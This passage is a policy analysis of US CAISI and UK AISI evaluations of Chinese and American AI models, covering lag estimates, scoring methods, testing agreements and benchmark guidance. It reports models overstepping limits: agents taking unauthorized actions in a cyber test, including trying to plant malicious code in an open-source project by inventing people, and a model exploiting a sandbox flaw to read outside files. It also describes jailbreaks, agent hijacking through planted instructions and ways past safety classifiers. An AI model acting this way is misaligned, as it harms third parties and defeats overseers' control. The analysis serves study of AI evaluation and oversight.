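DeepSeek's models did much worse on security than the American frontier models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times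 as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

In December 2025 CAISI published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, another Beijing company. It included the following scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
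| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
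| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The center called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That fits their tie on Cybench, but Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

The gap between V3.1 and the American models depends heavily on the task. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by less than one point on MMLU-Pro and by more than 33 on Cybench. Among open-weight models, V3.1 beat the American gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones, while Kimi beat gpt-oss on every benchmark except Cybench. So in 2025 an American company that wanted to run a model on its own servers had good technical reasons to pick a Chinese one, which the September announcement did not mention.

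Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, and with 7 percent in English. The center had added questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had a month after its own.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its fullest comparison, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five domains and compared the model with GPT-5.5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Opus 4.6. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. A limited number of outside parties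 may have seen that set.

| Benchmark | Status | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | public | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | held out | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
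| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | held out | 79 | no score | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Combined estimate | | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro's cyber score is partly an estimate, because the center ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and filled in the rest statistically.

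The two software tests show why held-out tasks matter. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from public code repositories, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is held out. Training on the public problems could explain the difference, but so could difficulty, since four models scored between 73 and 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, leaving less room for a gap. The largest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so training on public problems can't be the whole explanation.

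DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI judged it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

The cost comparison reversed the 2025 conclusion. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

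### From scores to a lag in months

To get from a table of scores to a lag in months, the center first reduces each model's results to one number. It uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of questions. The center chose the simplest version, in which model *i* has ability θᵢ, task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

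pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

The method's main advantage is that it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 80 percent, and model B has taken only a hard one and scored 50 percent. A has the higher average. Model C has taken both, scoring 80 percent on the easy benchmark and 20 percent on the hard one. C is as able as A, because they did equally well on the same tasks. If the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard, C's odds of solving a hard task are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and B's are 1 to 1. B's odds are four times as high, so its ability is higher than C's, and therefore A's, by ln 4, or about 1.39. *The Scaling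 Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study, found that simple averaging can go badly wrong when many results are missing and tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The center's data fit that description, covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models, some of them much older than the newest tests.

The center reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 percent of the time. The differences on whole benchmarks are smaller because benchmarks include tasks that nearly every model solves or nearly every model fails.

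The center plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those more able than every earlier model from that country. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag, which the center put at about eight months.

The statistical error in the estimate for V4 Pro matters much less than the choice of benchmarks and their weights. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points, the best public American model gained some 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the 28-point margin of error for V4 Pro equals about half a month of progress. The center gave the five domains equal weight, so the three mathematics tests, on which every model scored at least 90 percent, together counted as much as all the cyber tests. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, may have carried a fifth of the weight by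 itself.

The formula also assumes that a single ability underlies every task, so that a model better at chemistry is equally better at hacking, but real models are more uneven. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Han Jiang and colleagues cautioned that AI benchmark data often differ from the data for which the method was developed. An exam board may have thousands of students answering each question, but the center had at most 35 models attempting each task, so its estimates of each task's difficulty must be rough.

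Outsiders can repeat the calculations only if they have the result for each model on each task. In its V4 Pro report, the center gives totals for each benchmark and promises a longer account of the method. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing results task by task. It notes that such data can also show whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something irrelevant, such as formatting. The center could publish these results for its public benchmarks without revealing any secret questions.

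### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The center's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, estimated the model's lag overall and in cyber. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The center fitted a separate statistical model to the cyber results, so the cyber estimate does not assume that hacking and mathematics depend on the same ability.

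Much of China's apparent progress in narrowing the overall gap, from eight months in May to six in July, may come from changes in the mix of tests and from GLM-5.2's stronger cyber results. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on every mathematics, science and software test in the July report. The center had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done poorly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

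The report also contains an unusually clear example of how elicitation affects scores. On the mathematics tests, the center used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a few lines about how to format an answer. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. On a set of equally hard questions, a fall from 98.6 to 93.6 percent would equal a drop of about 270 points on the center's scale. The effect on the combined estimate is much smaller, because mathematics is only one domain and nearly perfect scores carry little statistical information.

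Two weeks later the center and UK AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Moonshot's new model a week after its release. The company had not yet published the weights, and its hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests, so the model was harder to test than one already available for download.

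Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In the July report, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9, and the institutes did not explain the change. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

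The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. These averages are hard to interpret because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explained. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

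In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its assessment of 17 September, the center called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

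### Objections to the comparisons

The choice of comparison models affects every one of these findings. In 2025 the center compared DeepSeek's best model with the best of several American ones, which was sometimes GPT-5 and sometimes Opus 4. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table above. For the 2026 cost comparison, the center excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text for which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the closest rival, but it doesn't show how much a customer would save by using V4 Pro instead of Opus 4.6.

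The center has a strong reply on its choice of benchmarks. It wrote that it had committed to its whole set of tests in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results", whereas DeepSeek chose which results to put in its own report. Committing in advance prevents the most obvious kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the chosen tests represent AI ability in general. The report's side-by-side chart also shows only those of the center's benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, so the chart alone gives a worse impression of V4 Pro than the full table does.

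Comparing closed with open models causes a different problem. In its July 2026 safeguards tests, the center left the American companies' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters. The center argues that people who download GLM-5.2 would run it that way. That is reasonable for a criminal, who would remove any filter, but less so for a bank, which could add its own. The fairest way to separate the effect of openness from that of nationality is to compare Chinese models with an American open-weight model. The center tested one, gpt-oss, in 2025, but NIST's announcement gave no separate security rates for it.

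For the capability tests, by contrast, the center had the American companies' filters switched off. But an attacker choosing a tool in July 2026 would have faced those filters. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, so it might have helped that attacker more than a stronger American model whose filters blocked the request.

The center runs Chinese models on its own servers, where their developers can't see the held-out test questions, but it sends the questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Unless the terms of service prevent it, an American company could see and keep the questions, and its next model might benefit. Repeated use of PortBench could therefore favor American models over time, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

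Critics can most easily attack the tests on political grounds. When the 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase "adversary AI", which Lutnick had also used. The test of political content counts only one party's narratives, so it can't show whether American models have a political slant.

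None of this makes the scores wrong, and the 2026 reports are better evidence of the center's fairness than its announcements are. They include results favorable to Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's apparently better resistance to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. Before testing V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the center also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. Anyone with enough computing power can download the models and do the same on the public benchmarks.

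The UK government has also measured the lag. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matches the center's estimate of four months. On another measure it was closer to Opus 4.5, which is about seven months older than GLM-5.2. Both institutes' results suggest that the cyber lag in mid-2026 was several months, but the difference between four and seven months could matter a great deal to a rule.

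### What a lag can tell a lawmaker

A lag is most useful for estimating how long a restriction will keep a capability scarce. Suppose a law delays the release of an American model because of its hacking ability, and open-weight models are four months behind in hacking. Everyone, including criminals, will probably have a similar tool about four months later, with no safeguards its developer can enforce. Software companies would have about four months to fix the flaws the model can find. A lawmaker could use the estimate to set the length of a delay, and to reject a permanent restriction that would stop working within the year.

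Congress has already used the center's results in this way. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited the center's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But that ranking doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 is behind the closed models. To describe that gap, the committees' foreword relied on an unnamed American developer, evidently Anthropic, which had compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview from five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the center's own measurement of the gap would be better evidence for a law.

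Other estimates of the overall lag vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months in its report *Red Lines* (2026), according to a translation on the Chinese site Huxiu. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI took a week for its limited test of Kimi K3 and about three weeks for GLM-5.2, so a 72-hour report would probably cover just a few automated tests.

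The GLM-5.2 report also contains evidence about revenue thresholds, because it gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in California's law. So a company well below the threshold made what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world, with cyber skills that American companies had reached only four months earlier. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if that continues it will pass $500 million in 2028, long after the company released GLM-5.2.

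The reports are much less useful for judging compute thresholds, because they give no training compute for any model. If officials knew that V4 Pro had matched GPT-5 with far fewer operations, they would have a good argument that a threshold of 10^26 was too high.

The comparisons would have been relevant to the export rule of January 2025, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. If "weaker" meant scoring lower on tests, GPT-5.4 mini, at 749 points, might have become exempt when V4 Pro appeared at 800. But the 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54, so officials could not have been confident about which model was stronger and would have needed a rule for ties.

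The lag between two models doesn't show whether either is dangerous. The scale has no point at which harm begins, and GPT-5.5 would be 460 points ahead of V4 Pro whether both were harmless or both could shut down a power grid. A lag can also change because the leader slows down or speeds up. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, and that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as newer models appeared. The downloadable model had not become less capable in that time.

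The Last Ones comes closer to the evidence that a capability threshold needs. The two institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A legislature could write a threshold around such a test, for example by covering any model that completes the attack in at least 10 percent of attempts. Kimi K3 met that threshold exactly, with one success in ten attempts, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The center would have to run the test many more times before a court could rely on the result.

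## The mostly unpublished tests of American models under voluntary agreements

Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can see how far the model got in each test. They can't see this for the American models that the center tests before release, although the center often has better access to those models. Their developers give it internal documents and let it test versions that customers can't buy. For models tested since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, outsiders depend mainly on what the developers choose to disclose.

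### The terms of the agreements

When the center signed the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies were therefore an intended audience for its findings.

On 5 May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships, which NIST did not name, to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* took these to be earlier deals with the same three companies, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*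 identified them as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies.

Under the agreements, the center can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the companies. NIST listed the aims as sharing information, driving "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It did not mention helping to write or revise laws. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's agreement covers tests of its frontier models and their safeguards. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

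NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This describes a common practice, not necessarily an obligation, so a developer that supplied only the public version might still be complying with its agreement.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A realistic test of whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon may contain classified information, so testers can't run it on an ordinary cloud server. The results would probably be classified too. In that case the developer might not be allowed to publish its score, and some of its own engineers might never see it.

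Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that the center convenes. Experts from other agencies helped with the o1 test, and the taskforce makes that kind of help routine. It also lets officials outside the Commerce Department, including those from agencies that help set thresholds, learn about a model's abilities.

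The developers keep most of the control. NIST's announcement mentioned no duty for them to fix what the center finds or to publish anything, and it left out how long the testers get with each model and who may publish the results. The confidentiality terms therefore have to be inferred from practice, and the center has left the companies to describe its findings. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, says that nobody else in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to the center, and that the Commerce Department removed its web page on the new agreements in May without explanation.

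### More than 40 evaluations

NIST reported completing "more than 40 such evaluations" but did not say how many reports had been published. By 5 May 2026 the center had published five known reports on particular models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the DeepSeek models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The word "such" seems to refer to tests under the agreements. If so, the total excludes the Chinese models, and the center had published two of more than 40 evaluations, or less than 5 percent. If the total includes the Chinese models, the center had published about one in eight. Either way, the number of American models it had tested is uncertain, because it may have tested some several times. Anthropic, for example, gave it several versions of the same safeguards.

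Since May the center has published reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, bringing the known total to eight. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, but all three reports came out after that, so any ban can't have covered every model.

### The joint security work of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two governments' testers. These posts contain the most detailed public findings from the center's work with American developers since the o1 report.

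OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other parts of the product's design. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. This attack succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

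If the center's staff had stopped after their first analysis, they would have reported two harmless flaws. The severity of the finding depended on how long they kept trying, just as a score on a hacking test depends on elicitation. OpenAI gave a success rate, which is unusually precise for this kind of account, but didn't give the number of attempts. Five successes in ten attempts would put the true rate between about 24 and 76 percent, while 50 in 100 would put it between 40 and 60.

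OpenAI mentioned in the same post that the center had been evaluating its models' abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology for more than a year. It gave no results, although these are the measurements that would bear on a capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that watch for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both institutes tested several versions before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to full, and access to its design documents, its detailed content rules and the filters' scores during testing. Anthropic and the institutes were in touch daily during critical phases.

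The testers found several ways past the filters, mostly by disguising or misrepresenting harmful text. Anthropic patched some of these individually. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. The testers also built software that improved its own attacks step by step, and Anthropic was still using the results when it wrote the post.

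Anthropic credited these findings to "government red-teamers", so a reader can't tell which came from the center and which from the UK. OpenAI credited the center with the attack on ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI with more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI met with OpenAI's staff about weekly from May to August, and OpenAI built special configurations of its system for the tests.

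The center published no findings of its own from this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice published 13 days after the companies' posts, referred readers to the companies' websites for details, as UK AISI had done earlier. Neither company reported how many flaws remained open, and publishing a list of them would have helped attackers.

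### Credit in the system cards

Outsiders might also learn what the center found from system cards. The 2024 documents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 said little about the institutes' tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that the center found.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes unusually heavy testing. Human experts and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years of work for a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The company concluded that the models fell short of "Critical", the top cyber level in its own framework. In its tests they could find software flaws and parts of working attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended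 target by themselves. The center could have checked that claim, since that same month it and UK AISI tested American models on a simulated network attack for the Kimi K3 assessment, but they published only averages for the American models.

The center may have gone uncredited for several reasons. It may not have tested these models, though Transformer's two sources described its testing of frontier models as continuing. It may have measured raw capability, which produces scores, while UK AISI attacked the safeguards, which reveals vulnerabilities. The findings may be classified, or the developers may have left something out. UK AISI, with its larger budget, may also have found more. Transformer leans toward the view that the British testers have been better at this work. The 2025 posts give that view some support, since OpenAI received more than a dozen reports from the UK and described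 two flaws found by the center. But the two institutes had different jobs in that project, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists CAISI as one of the company's outside evaluators, alongside UK AISI and METR, without describing any findings. This confirms that testing took place at some point but doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

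### What the UK institute publishes

UK AISI has no power to compel tests either, but it has published findings about American models that were embarrassing for their developers. In the summer of 2026 it reported on 122 runs of a cyber test. In 10 runs the models took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). In the worst case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human on the project's side rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

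UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledged that this did not reflect commercial use. The result is still useful in a way that the 2025 posts are not, because it includes the total number of runs. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 percent if the runs were independent. The figure pools at least two models, so it isn't a rate for Mythos 5 alone.

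Private evaluators sometimes publish too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, before its release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests and answered 99 percent of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk requests with the help of filters outside the model, so the 66 percent may partly reflect how much of OpenAI's protection was switched on. Still, SecureBio published this unflattering result about a model it had tested with OpenAI's permission, and it thanked the company. Evaluators with pre-release access can therefore publish their results, at least when the developer agrees.

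In September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to the Financial Times report that Ticong summarized. The reason is unclear. Some readers may suspect that Anthropic was avoiding another bad report, because the findings on Mythos 5 were only weeks old. A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations because of its cyber and biology skills, which excluded a foreign government's testers. But Mythos 5 had been under a similar restriction, and UK AISI had tested it anyway.

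Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. All three models had gone on sale on 22 September, so UK AISI could presumably use them as any customer could, but the ordinary safeguards would have blocked many of its tests. UK AISI continued to publish other work, including technical guidance in October on gaps in evaluating frontier models, according to Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026).

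The British reports had partly made up for the center's silence. If American officials test first and publish nothing, and UK AISI has to wait, the public has no government findings when a model comes out. For Mythos 5.1, it had the developer's account. Anthropic wrote in the system card that an external testing partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The company did not name the partner in its summary, rated the incident low severity and said it was reporting it "for transparency". The rating may well be right, since reading files does less damage than changing them, but Anthropic was judging its own model, and readers don't know whether the partner agreed.

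Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. UK AISI, which had found misbehavior in the earlier model, had no chance to check the improvement before release.

### When the developer decides what to report

A developer's admission that testers broke its safeguards is good evidence that they did, because companies have little reason to invent such failures. Anthropic's statement that one jailbreak forced it to restructure its defenses is especially believable. These accounts are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because outsiders don't know what the developers left out.

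Suppose the center tests 100 models and finds a serious problem in 30. Developers disclose half of the clean results and a tenth of the problems. From the 35 clean results and three problems made public, a reader would estimate that 8 percent of models have a serious problem, instead of 30 percent. Of the 62 undisclosed results, 27 are problems, or 44 percent. So a reader who knows that the center tested a model should be somewhat more worried if the developer doesn't mention the result.

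Selective publication can also favor tests that found problems over tests that found none. In the 2025 posts, the companies mostly reported problems because they had fixed them and the fixes made a good story about cooperation. Lawmakers therefore can't correct even roughly for the selection in developers' accounts, since its direction depends on which results a company finds worth publishing.

Economists have argued that this sort of selection should undo itself. The developer with the best result has a reason to publish it. Readers then assume that the silent developers did worse, so the developer with the next best result publishes too, and so on until only the worst is silent. For this to work, readers have to know who took the test, and developers must be free to disclose their results. Here readers know the total, more than 40, but no names, and even a developer with a good score has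 a reason to say nothing if the result is classified.

The center could fix part of this without revealing any vulnerability. Once a model was released, it could publish the model's name, the version it tested, how many days it had and the areas it covered. These details might reveal something about a developer's release schedule, but that information loses most of its value after the release. Readers could then at least notice when a system card omitted the center's findings and ask why.

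The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the government's classified cyber threshold. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Their staff could also review CAISI's unpublished tests and state publicly whether the results supported a given conclusion. The public would have to trust these reviewers, but that's easier than trusting a company's summary of its own test.

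Even complete reporting of the kind in the 2025 posts would provide little evidence for most legal thresholds. The flaw in ChatGPT Agent affected one product for a short time, so it doesn't help determine whether 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue is the right line. It could support a rule requiring developers to let outsiders attack their products, since OpenAI's own testing had missed it. The evidence for a capability threshold would be the scores of models without safeguards, which neither the center nor the developers have published from this work.

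Officials in the executive branch may have seen those scores. State legislators in California and New York have no comparable way to get them, so the same tests could influence a federal threshold but not a state one. A federal agency would also have trouble basing an ordinary regulation on unpublished scores, because courts have generally expected agencies to disclose the technical data behind a rule for public comment. A president who sets a threshold by executive order doesn't have to go through that process.

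## Benchmark guidance, private test sets and the DualChem benchmark

The center has kept most of its scores for American models private, but it and other parts of NIST have published a good deal about how to measure what AI models can do. Legislators can learn from these documents how much a score depends on the tester's choices, which matters most for a capability threshold. The documents don't identify which models are dangerous.

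### The draft guidance on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and come partly from CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with American companies.

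CAISI first recommends that evaluators write down what a test is supposed to measure and how people will use the result. Evaluators should then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. For example, if a legislature wanted to cover models that could help an amateur make a nerve agent, evaluators would have to use chemistry questions because nobody can safely test that ability directly. Under CAISI's advice they would state this in writing, but someone would still need evidence that a model's answers predict whether it could really help make the weapon.

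The next part of the draft covers how to run the test. CAISI wants scores to be comparable between models, to reflect real use and to be affordable, and these aims often conflict. For example, a model with internet access may look up the answers, so CAISI treats the decision whether to allow it as especially important. But a real hacker's model would have internet access, so a test without it may understate the danger.

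CAISI recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with checkable answers that don't change over time, and less useful when a person takes part. This is a serious limitation for chemical and biological risks, where the main concern is uplift, or how much a model helps a person cause harm.

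Researchers at Princeton sent comments based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used twelve measures of reliability drawn from safety-critical engineering. Their preliminary results are consistent with reports that AI agents perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. That gap matters to a company buying an agent. Lawmakers can take only limited reassurance from it about misuse, because a criminal can often tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten.

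CAISI took comments on the initial draft until 31 March 2026 but does not appear to have published a final version. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still used the initial draft as its main reference.

### The international practices

The network consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The center founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2026 the network published a first list of agreed practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST said one aim of American participation was to counter "authoritarian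 influence", but the July guidance is technical and has no obvious political slant.

One of the network's most useful recommendations for a legal test is to split the questions into separate groups, with two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for refining the set-up and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Evaluators usually try out prompts and settings before the real test. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will tend to be too high, because they will have kept the prompts and settings that happened to work on those questions.

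On a benchmark of 100 questions, that might leave 25 for the final score. A score of 60 percent on 25 questions has a 95 percent interval from about 41 to 79 percent, which is too wide for a legal threshold. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. For a margin of 3 points, the final group alone would need about 1,000 questions.

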